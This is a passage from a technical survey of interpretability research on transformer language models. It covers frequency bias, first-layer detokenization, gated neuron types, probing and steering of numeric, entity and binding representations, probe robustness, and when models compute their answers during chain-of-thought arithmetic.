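The researchers also argued that the frequency information enters only in the prediction head, because BERT-base's vectors are almost perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ just before the model adds it (the average absolute cosine is 0.08). But other directions could carry frequency too, and in GPT-2 large and xl they probably do, since these models still match the word frequencies well without $\boldsymbol{\beta}$.

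Scaling $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ down during generation makes GPT-2's text more varied, but it soon ruins the text from GPT-2 small. Removing $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ entirely raised GPT-2 small's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, from 19.4 to 65.9. It also lowered the model's score on MAUVE, which compares generated texts with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.85 to 0.01. Halving $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ in GPT-2 large raised the diversity of word sequences from 0.47 to 0.50 and MAUVE from 0.90 to 0.91, while perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9.

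The gain in MAUVE is tiny and depends on the sampling method, which in this test discarded the least likely words at every step. When the program could pick any word, halving $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lowered GPT-2 large's MAUVE score from 0.77 to 0.53. A smaller $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ makes all rare words more likely, including those that make no sense in the context, so something else has to filter those out.

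### Which tokens the first layer joins

GPT-2 often receives a word in pieces, such as "Liber" and "tarian". Many researchers believe that the early layers put the pieces back together, a step they call detokenization. Earlier evidence for it came from probes and interventions on selected texts. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for it in the parameters of the smallest GPT-2. ("Weight" in their title means a parameter, not an attention weight.)

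The first layer is suited to this because its possible inputs are known in advance. Each is a token vector $\boldsymbol{e}_i$ plus a position vector $\boldsymbol{p}_i$, which normalization divides by their joint standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The other steps of normalization are linear, so Kamoda and colleagues merged them into the query and key matrices. Multiplying a query $\boldsymbol{x}_i\boldsymbol{W}^Q + \boldsymbol{b}^Q$ with a key $\boldsymbol{x}_j\boldsymbol{W}^K + \boldsymbol{b}^K$ gives four products. The two that contain $\boldsymbol{b}^K$ are the same for every token $j$, so they cancel out in the softmax. Two products remain:

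$$s_{i,j} = \boldsymbol{x}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{x}_j^\top + \boldsymbol{b}\boldsymbol{x}_j^\top, \qquad \boldsymbol{W} = \boldsymbol{W}^Q\boldsymbol{W}^{K\top}, \qquad \boldsymbol{b} = \boldsymbol{b}^Q\boldsymbol{W}^{K\top}$$

Replacing each $\boldsymbol{x}$ with $(\boldsymbol{e} + \boldsymbol{p})/\sigma$ splits the score into six terms:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\boldsymbol{e}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top + \boldsymbol{p}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top + \boldsymbol{p}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top + \boldsymbol{e}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{\boldsymbol{b}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top + \boldsymbol{b}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

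| Term | Depends on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| $\boldsymbol{e}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top$ | both tokens | In some heads, high for tokens that form a word or name |
| $\boldsymbol{p}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top$ | both positions | Wave-shaped, with high values for nearby tokens |
| $\boldsymbol{p}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top$ and $\boldsymbol{e}_i\boldsymbol{W}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top$ | one token and one position | Little effect on attention |
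| $\boldsymbol{b}\boldsymbol{e}_j^\top$ | token $j$ alone | In several heads, higher for rarer tokens |
| $\boldsymbol{b}\boldsymbol{p}_j^\top$ | position $j$ alone | Rises almost steadily toward recent positions |

To see which tokens a head connects, the researchers fixed the current token and computed the first term for all 50,257 vocabulary entries. For "iens", head 7 scores " sap" highest and "Al" second, which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "chloride", the head's eight highest-scoring tokens include "aluminum", "copper", "vinyl" and "sodium".

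They then tested all the heads against counts of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the tokens that precede the current one all rank above the rest, and 0.5 for a random order. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81 and head 1 scored 0.40. The test covers more than detokenization, because most adjacent tokens in English text are separate words. A head could also score well by favoring common tokens regardless of the current token.

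Detokenization also requires the model to attend to nearby tokens, and the position terms together concentrate attention on the last few. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with average attention weights on real text at position 500. It fit head 7 well but not head 1, which mostly attends to the current token, because the token term in head 1 gives identical tokens scores of up to about 127, while the position terms vary by only about 40. The full six-term decomposition is exact, so a prediction based on it can fail only if it leaves out some of the terms.

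The parameters also contain a possible cause of attention sinks in GPT-2. The first position vector has an exceptionally large variance, so normalization shrinks the first token's strongly negative score toward zero. The first token can then score higher than the others, although at position 500 the preference for nearby tokens outweighs this effect in some heads.

The study explains where the first layer attends, but not what it outputs. As the norm-based studies showed, a large attention weight can be paired with a short vector, and a head that attends from "iens" to " sap" need not produce a vector that means "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues also pointed out that a word with only one token needs no joining, and hadn't found what turns the process off in that case. The method is also hard to transfer to newer models, because many have no constants in their queries, which removes the last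 two terms, and use rotary embedding instead of position vectors.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron in a feed-forward network responds to some directions in the hidden state and adds another direction to it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these directions in 12 models with gated feed-forward networks. Each neuron in such a network has two input vectors and one output vector, and it adds

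$$\mathrm{Swish}\left(\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot \boldsymbol{x}\right)\left(\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot \boldsymbol{x}\right)\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

to the hidden state, where $\boldsymbol{x}$ is the normalized hidden state. Swish is similar to GELU, which some of the models use instead, and both turn negative numbers into small negative ones.

Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons by the cosines between these vectors, counting a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero. This threshold is strict, because two random vectors with thousands of entries have a cosine very close to zero. For cosines involving the gate, only the size matters, because reversing both $\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{out}}$ flips the sign of the cosine between gate and output without changing the neuron's behavior.

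| Cosine of input and output | Output aligned with gate | Output not aligned with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Enrichment neurons add more of the direction they detect, and depletion neurons remove some of it. The conditional types do so depending on a different direction, which their gate detects. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 percent of neurons write to a direction they read. This share rises to 50 percent in layers 7 to 11, and over 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between neurons' input and output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end.

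Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the early neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the hidden state represents Ireland, and that the late ones remove what the model no longer needs for its prediction. They planned to test this by ablation. The cosines alone can't show how much influence a neuron has, because they are the same whether the neuron is active on every token or on none.

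"Weakening Neurons: An Input-Output Functionality in Transformers with Outsize Influence", written with Hilal AlQuabeh and Inui, continues this work. The Tohoku NLP Group announced it for EMNLP 2026. "Weakening" is probably a new name for depletion. A large influence would be notable because the two depletion types together make up less than 5 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Closed gates reverse the effect

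The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate is open, meaning that the gate's input is positive. When that input is negative, the same weights can have the opposite effect. Suppose a neuron has $\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{in}} = \boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{out}} = (1, 0)$ and $\boldsymbol{w}_{\mathrm{gate}} = (0, 1)$. For the vector (2, 3), Swish returns 2.86 and the neuron adds (5.7, 0), which strengthens the direction it read. For (2, −1), Swish returns −0.27 and the neuron adds (−0.54, 0), which weakens that direction.

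Gerstner and Schütze found a real example in OLMo-7B, where a depletion neuron for the word "again" sometimes reinforces it after the word "once". Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that such reversals add up, even though the output of a closed gate is small. In the ten gated models they examined, between 53 and 91 percent of neurons in the middle layers are strengthening neurons, but 62 to 83 percent of gates are closed at any given token. On average, a gated feed-forward network therefore writes against a direction that it reads, by 15 to 46 percent of that direction's size, which is the opposite of what one would expect from counting the types of neurons alone.

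They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. Before this training, the updates that adjacent layers added to the hidden state partly canceled each other out, with an average cosine of −0.184. The average rose to +0.021 afterwards, but only to −0.170 after the same training with an unchanged gate function. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text.

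This shows that one can misjudge even the sign of a neuron's effect from its parameters if one doesn't know how often its gate is open. It doesn't refute Gerstner and Schütze's classification, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan counted every neuron with even a slightly positive alignment as strengthening, and they averaged over all directions, a fifth to a third of which the network amplifies. The few neurons with open gates could still do the enriching that Gerstner and Schütze had in mind.

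### Coverage and the middle layers

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and the first layer's parameters determine a token term for each pair. No sample of text could cover them all, so reading parameters is a good way to look for rare behavior that a test set would miss. But most pairs never occur, and the parameters don't show which ones do. Kamoda and colleagues needed text counts to tell which heads join real words, and Kobayashi and colleagues needed word counts to recognize that the bonuses follow frequency.

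These two studies concern the first layer and the prediction head because each vocabulary entry has its own vector at both ends of the model, so researchers know what the vectors stand for. A common way to interpret parameters elsewhere is to project them onto the vocabulary, as *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) notes. Researchers multiply a neuron's weight vector by the vector of every vocabulary entry and list the words that match best. Gerstner and Schütze did this for their detailed examples, but chose neurons from the last layers, whose output goes almost directly to the prediction head. A neuron in a middle layer may write a direction that matches no word and that only another component uses.

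Another approach compares components with each other instead of with words. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses parameters to estimate how strongly each neuron's output can affect later attention heads. Some of these are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. For four of the five induction heads examined in GPT-2, the estimated input from neurons is among the three weakest in the head's layer.

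The map still ranks the neurons that feed these heads, and the ranking could be tested by ablation. In both models tested, replacing the activations of the top 100 neurons with their averages removed less than 1 percent of the benefit of induction. Support for induction is spread over hundreds of neurons, so even a top-ranked neuron may hardly matter by itself.

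## Finding numbers, entities and relations in hidden states

The middle layers are hard to interpret from parameters because nobody knows in advance what their vectors represent. Researchers can also choose a property they already know, such as people's birth years, and search the hidden states for it. On a RIKEN poster, Inui's team asks what information hidden states encode and how the model uses it. In most of its studies, the team takes these questions in that order, first looking for a few directions that predict the property, then moving the hidden state along them and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

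### Partial least squares

The first step usually uses partial least squares (PLS) regression. Ordinary regression would be useless here because a hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers. With data on 1,000 people, it could fit any list of birth years exactly, even a randomly shuffled one.

PLS avoids this by reducing the hidden state to a few directions before it predicts anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) does so too, but it picks the directions in which the hidden states vary most, for whatever reason. PLS picks the direction with the largest covariance with the property:

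$$\boldsymbol{w} = \frac{\boldsymbol{X}^\top\boldsymbol{y}}{\|\boldsymbol{X}^\top\boldsymbol{y}\|}$$

Each row of $\boldsymbol{X}$ is one person's hidden state, and $\boldsymbol{y}$ lists the birth years, both with their averages subtracted. After finding a direction, PLS removes what it accounts for and searches for the next one.

Suppose there are four people and the hidden states have only two entries:

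| Person | Hidden state | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, −1) | 1880 |
| B | (−10, −1) | 1880 |
| C | (10, 1) | 1920 |
| D | (−10, 1) | 1920 |

The average year is 1900, so $\boldsymbol{y}$ is (−20, −20, 20, 20), $\boldsymbol{X}^\top\boldsymbol{y}$ is (0, 80) and $\boldsymbol{w}$ is (0, 1). PCA would use the first entry, which varies ten times as much as the second but is unrelated to birth years. PLS uses the second entry and predicts a birth year of 1900 plus 20 times its value.

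In the second step, the researcher adds (0, 2) to A's hidden state, changing it to (10, 1), and asks the model when A was born. If the answer changes to about 1920, the direction affects the answer. If it is still 1880, the direction may only correlate with whatever the model uses to answer. PLS can find only properties the researcher has labeled, whereas sparse autoencoders search for features without labels.

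### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model about roughly 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the hidden state of the last token of each name. They then used partial least squares (PLS) regression to predict the model's own answers from these hidden states, whether or not those answers were correct.

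They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the answers that the regression explains. In Llama 2 13B, $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for five of the properties and 0.43 for elevation. Seven directions gave an $R^2$ of 0.91 for birth years. The regression failed when the researchers shuffled the answers or used random vectors. In all the models, two to six directions achieved 95 percent of the best fit, whereas Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used 50 to 100 directions from PCA for similar properties.

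With an $R^2$ of 0.91, the typical error is still $\sqrt{1 - 0.91} = 0.3$ times the standard deviation of the answers. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the regression would typically be off by 30 years, and information about the person's rough era could be enough for that accuracy.

Heinzerling and Inui intervened by adding multiples of a single direction to the hidden states of up to four tokens at and around the name, in five neighboring layers. The table shows how this changed Llama 2 13B's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

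| Strength of the edit | Answer, first PLS direction | Answer, fifth PLS direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The year mostly rises with the strength of the edit, but in jumps, and the first direction produces a strange 1619. The rank correlation between strength and year is 0.91 for the first direction and 0.98 for the fifth, so the direction that PLS ranks highest doesn't change the answer the most regularly. Population answers also jump. For the German town of Zittau, a small edit along the first population direction changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and stronger edits changed it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are roughly the populations of China and the Earth, which probably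 occur often in the training data.

Heinzerling and Inui repeated the test for each property on 100 people or places that they had not used for fitting. The average correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. PLS predicted elevation worst, but population and longitude well. How well a probe predicts a property is therefore a poor guide to how well the property's direction controls the answer.

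The edits also changed answers about other properties. Moving the birth-year direction moved death years too, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because people rarely live past 100. But the edits also affected less closely related properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In Llama 2 13B, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low figures for population and longitude, so the paper probably averaged them differently.) Heinzerling and Inui suggested that the smaller model has a shared direction for small and large numbers in general, while the larger one also has directions for specific properties. If so, moving a "birth-year direction" partly changes the size of numbers in general.

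### Comparing two people

A model might use such a direction to state a number but not to reason with it. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this with questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and kept only people and places whose birth year, death year or latitude the model had stated correctly. With the best of ten prompts, the model answered 75.6 percent of the birth-year comparisons and 74.8 percent of the death-year comparisons correctly, but only 56.0 percent of the latitude comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

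PLS with five directions had an $R^2$ above 0.8 for all three properties. El-Shangiti and colleagues then moved the second name's hidden state along the first PLS direction, while leaving the first name unchanged, and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. For birth and death years, it changed clearly more often than with a random direction, but for latitude the difference was small. The model also compares latitudes little better than chance, so it hardly uses the latitude information in its hidden states.

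The intervention worked only in about the first half of the layers, as one would expect if the model has by then passed the information to later tokens, where it produces the answer. The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, Qwen got at most 58.1 percent of the comparisons right, and less than 10 percent with four of the ten prompts, so changes in its answers are hard to interpret.

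The measure also has a weakness: it counts every changed answer. Moving the second person's birth year later should turn some answers from no to yes but none from yes to no. El-Shangiti and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves both numbers and then compares them, but testing that would have required counting the two kinds of change separately. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the birth-year direction influences the comparison.

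### Different names for one entity

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the hidden states for mentions of the same entity lie close together. Names don't match entities one to one, since "Georgia" can be a country or a U.S. state, and "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. They used about 160,000 sentences with labeled entities and five causal models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B. A causal model's hidden state for a name can't reflect the words that come after it, so they entered each sentence twice and took the hidden state from the second copy.

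Sakata and colleagues' score is high if the hidden states near an entity's average hidden state include all of that entity's mentions and no others. Random vectors with many dimensions scored almost perfectly, probably because an entity's average includes each of its own mentions. They therefore reduced all vectors to 20 dimensions, where this effect is small. Llama 2 7B still scored 0.90, 3 percent less than with all 4,096 dimensions.

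They reduced the hidden states with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The scores therefore show that 20 dimensions are enough to tell the entities apart, not that the model relies on these 20. The comparison with ordinary word vectors, which ignore context, is still fair because they reduced those in the same way. The word vectors did much worse.

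For ambiguous names, the models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the two Georgias had separated. For entities with several names, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.8. The models still had difficulty when an entity's names were very different. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored only 0.5 on the group that includes the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

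Sakata and colleagues also looked for a link between the hidden states and the model's output. They had Llama 2 7B complete sentences such as "X was founded in" with different names for the same organization. On average, the most common answer made up 71 percent of the answers when the names were similar and 39 percent when they were very different. They attributed the inconsistency to confusion between hidden states. However, each group had only 20 organizations, and an unusual name may be rare in the training data, which would hurt both the clustering and the answers.

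In one intervention, the researchers copied the hidden state of a mention, for instance of San Francisco, into a prompt asking which of two entities "X" referred to. With hidden states from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, so it can use identity information supplied this way. But the researchers copied the whole hidden state rather than just the 20 dimensions, and accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well the entity was separated from others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the clusters matter.

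### Which object is in which box

A model learns Popper's birth year in training, but it can get other facts only from its input. If a text begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", the model must connect each object with the right box to complete "Box Z contains the", which researchers call binding. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models mark a box and its content with a shared abstract label, a "binding ID".

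Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a label in texts with seven boxes. They applied PCA to the hidden states of the box names in the question. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lay along the first principal component in the order they appeared in the text.

They then moved the hidden state of the first box along this direction in six steps. One text lists coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. When asked about the box with the coffee, the model answered "stone" after one step, then "map", "map" again, "string", "watch" and "meat". These answers follow the order of the list, except that "map" is repeated in place of "coat". An edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce this order, so this is strong evidence that the direction helps select the answer. Dai and colleagues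 found similar results in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

To test whether the direction instead encoded the token's position in the text, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text. This shifts every token but keeps the order of the boxes. The direction still followed the order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

In another control, Dai and colleagues changed the texts so that they mentioned the same objects and boxes but no longer connected them. The direction followed the order almost as closely as before, so they concluded that it mainly encodes order rather than the relation between a box and its content. "Binding" therefore seems too strong a word. Matching the third box with the third object is enough in lists like these, but real texts are rarely so regular.

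### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, moved on to texts in which each entity has several relations. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city then has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation:

| | Relation 1: origin | Relation 2: residence |
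|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers fitted PLS to predict both numbers from the hidden states of words like "Berlin" in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Two to five directions were enough, and the words formed a rough grid along the first two, with one cell for each pair of numbers.

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which a model can't answer by copying a phrase from the text. They proposed that the model takes the relation number from "Perm" and the entity number from "Jose", then looks up the word in the matching cell. When they shifted the relation number of the example city by one, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the next cell rose. Shifting the entity number of the person in the question,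 or either number at the last token, had the corresponding effect.

They also moved an answer word's hidden state to 10,000 sampled points across the grid. The word's score was highest when the hidden state was in the word's own cell and fell gradually with distance. Stronger pushes along the grid's directions lowered answer accuracy considerably, while pushes along random directions had little or no effect.

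The relation number partly reflects meaning as well as count, since words for similar relations, such as hating and disliking a job, were close together in the grid. The grid stayed largely the same when the researchers reordered or removed some of the later facts. Directions fitted on the changed texts predicted the numbers in the original texts with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

Directions fitted on one topic, such as cities, predicted the numbers for other topics with varying success. The fit improved when Dai and colleagues first added a correction vector to the hidden states, and they took this as evidence that the grids share a structure across topics. But their formula has a separate correction for each cell, equal to the average difference between the two topics. These corrections move every cell's average to the right place, however the cells were arranged before. The improvement alone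 is therefore weak evidence, and a single correction for the whole grid would be a stricter test.

The researchers suggested using the grid to monitor what a model has inferred from a text. In one test, each text indirectly stated which of two people, such as a nurse and a CEO, was female. The grid identified the right person in 95 percent of cases when the text fitted the stereotype and 94 percent when it contradicted it. Almost all the texts in the study, including these, were artificial. In a collection of real documents, the researchers found the signal when passages resembled the training examples.

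### Present or used

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledged the more basic problem that, as long as different prompts lead to different hidden states, anything one can work out from the prompt can in principle also be worked out from the hidden state. A probe's success therefore shows only that the information is easy to extract, and there is no agreed way to measure how easy.

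Interventions are the reply to this objection, but they don't cover all the findings:

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| A few directions predict six numeric properties | Prediction |
| Moving along these directions changes the number in the answer | Intervention |
| Birth-year and death-year directions influence comparisons | Intervention |
| Hidden states contain latitude during comparisons | Prediction; the intervention had little effect |
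| Mentions of the same entity cluster together | Prediction |
| An order direction helps select the content of a box | Intervention |
| The grid of entities and relations helps select the answer | Intervention |
| The grids for different topics share a structure | Prediction |

One weakness of interventions is that the edited hidden state may never occur in normal use. Heinzerling and Inui tried to avoid this by keeping each edit within the range they had observed along that direction, and the 2026 grid study also took its target points from the observed range. This helps, but a hidden state can be normal along every direction and still combine values that never occur together, just as some adults are 1.95 meters tall and some weigh 45 kilograms, but rarely both.

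The 2024 study of boxes was less cautious. It used the formula

$$\boldsymbol{x}^* = \boldsymbol{x} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{B}^\top\left(\boldsymbol{B}\boldsymbol{x} + \beta v\right)$$

where $\boldsymbol{B}$ projects onto the chosen directions, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $v$ their size. With the value of 3 that Dai and colleagues used for $\alpha$, the formula as printed also multiplies the hidden state's existing position along the direction by four, which may take it far outside the normal range. They got similar results when they based the edits on the average difference between the first box and a later one, which reduces this concern.

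Comparisons with random directions are weak evidence that a chosen direction is specific to one property. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with any given direction, so a random push barely moves the hidden state along anything the model uses. The comparison does show that pushes of the same size don't generally change the answer. Directions for other properties are a better control, and in Heinzerling and Inui's study those had considerable side effects.

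The content of the answers best addresses the worry about unnatural states. An edit that just broke the model could easily flip a yes to a no, but it would be unlikely to produce later and later birth years or the next object on a list. The studies of birth years and boxes are therefore more convincing on this point than the one on comparisons.

### Whether probes work on new data

A direction may also work only on the kind of data used to find it. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, tested this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) by training over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. Their score is 1 if the probe ranks the answers as well as possible, 0 if it does the same as chance, and negative if it does worse than chance.

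The table shows results for short answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Both probes are small neural networks. The last column ranks answers by the probability the model assigned to them, which requires no training.

| Training data for the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
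| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The choice of layer makes a modest difference on familiar data and a large one on new data. But even the middle-layer probe is worse than the answer's probability on new data. For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on new data. These scores depend partly on the grading method. When a language model graded the answers for the test, the score on new data was 0.08 to 0.14 for long answers and up to 0.55 for short ones.

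Stacey and colleagues used PLS to see what goes wrong. The hidden states of better and worse answers were partly separate along directions fitted on the same dataset, but mostly overlapped along directions fitted on a different task. Probes trained anew on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states still contained the information, but along different directions.

This is a reason for caution about the studies of numbers and binding, which use the same method and mostly artificial or uniform prompts. Heinzerling and Inui tested their birth-year direction on new people but asked about them in the same way. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, linear probes, the type most similar to PLS, were also sometimes much less robust than small neural networks. However, the results don't show that number directions would fail in the same way, because what makes an answer correct may differ more between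 tasks than a birth year does between prompts.

Other recent results on new data are mixed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that the performance of language proficiency probes dropped by 37.9 percent, apparently because they relied on the language and topic of the texts. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on artificial sentence pairs did better on tests with human judgments than a method based on the sentences' probabilities. Middle layers generally worked best there too.

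Interventions may help researchers choose features that remain reliable when prompts change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares ways of predicting whether a model will still answer correctly after changes such as typos or a switch to another language. Features with a causal role in the model's computation were significantly more reliable than other features, and one method based on them performed best in eight of ten tests.

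## When a model settles on its answer during step-by-step reasoning

In the studies of birth years and boxes, models answered with a single word or number. On longer problems, models do better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps may not show how the model reached its answer, even though they look like an explanation. The model could have worked out the answer while reading the problem and then written steps that lead to it.

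In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested which of the two happens in arithmetic. The revised version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), appeared in the Findings of EACL, the companion volume of a European NLP conference. All eight authors list Tohoku University or RIKEN as an affiliation.

### One problem, token by token

The problems are short equations with letters and single digits, for example:

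A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to lay out its steps. It then writes:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The models solved nearly 100 percent of these problems. To find out when the models have the values of B and A, Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token position and layer. Each probe picks one of the ten digits. No sum from the 10,000 training problems occurs in the 2,000 test problems, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "2 + 3" goes with 5. The researchers counted a value as readable from the first token at which a probe in any layer was more than 90 percent accurate.

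In Qwen2.5-7B, probes can first read the value of B just before the model writes the 5 in "B = 5", and the value of A just before it writes the 6 in "A = 6". The table shows the highest probe accuracy, in percent, at all five difficulty levels.

| Level | Example | While reading the problem | While writing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | A 35.8, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
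| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | A 49.2, B 21.6 | A 100, B 94.7 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | A 17.9, B 50.5 | A 97.4, B 100 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | A 17.2, B 47.7, C 43.7 | A 100, B 100, C 23.7 |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | A 18.1, B 22.6, C 50.6 | A 100, B 100, C 100 |

Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models compute their answers while writing the reasoning steps. This looks right for the final answer. At level 3, probes for the final answer, A, had an accuracy of exactly 17.8 percent before the steps began in five of the nine models tested, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. But the conclusion is too strong for the first intermediate values. Before the model has written anything, probes can read values that take one addition in 36 to 51 percent of problems, and for Qwen2.5-32B they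 read B at level 3 in 67.4 percent. The models seem to start the first addition while reading the problem, but not the second.

At level 4, C isn't needed for the answer, and the probes never decoded it reliably. Kudo and colleagues suggested that the models may avoid computing values they don't need. But the probes decoded C almost as well as B while the models were reading the problem, so if the models do avoid computing C, they do so only once they start writing.

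A model that writes the correct digit must have it by the token before, so the probes found each value about as late as possible. Their failure to find it earlier is the more informative result, but a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did badly where logistic probes and small neural networks did well. This is less of a problem for Kudo and colleagues, because a linear probe trained to pick the most likely digit, like theirs, is a logistic probe. The same paper found that values are also readable just before the model writes them in solutions to word problems, where its best probes identified the upcoming result with about 92 percent accuracy.

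### Replacing hidden states with those from another problem

Kudo and colleagues used patching to test whether the answer depends on the written steps. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a problem such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, whose answer is 7, and saved its hidden states. They then copied some of those states into a run on A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, whose answer is 6, and checked whether the model answered 7. Each patch covered one equation and four layers, and they kept the text of the steps fixed.

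Patches to the written steps could change the final answer, but patches to the problem had little effect. The same was true of intermediate values. For example, the 5 in "B = 5" depended on the "B = 2 + 3" the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the problem. In general, a patch changed the result only in the equation the model was completing, the last equation containing the sum it needed, or the last one stating a value it needed. Some other models also depended weakly on the problem.

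This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't simply retrieve a finished answer from the problem, although a value stored in several places could survive a patch to one of them. The preference for recent equations is less surprising, because the format requires the model to copy the relevant equations into its steps first. Once it has written "A = 1 + 5, A =", the text it just wrote contains everything it needs to get 6.

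Kudo and colleagues called the reasoning steps "faithful", meaning that the final answer depends on them. They explicitly left out the question of whether the steps follow from something the model had computed before it began to write.

### Shallow cues far from the goal

The models in these experiments hardly had to decide what to do next, because the examples showed them the order of the steps. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, studied that decision, using only what the models wrote. A typical problem is:

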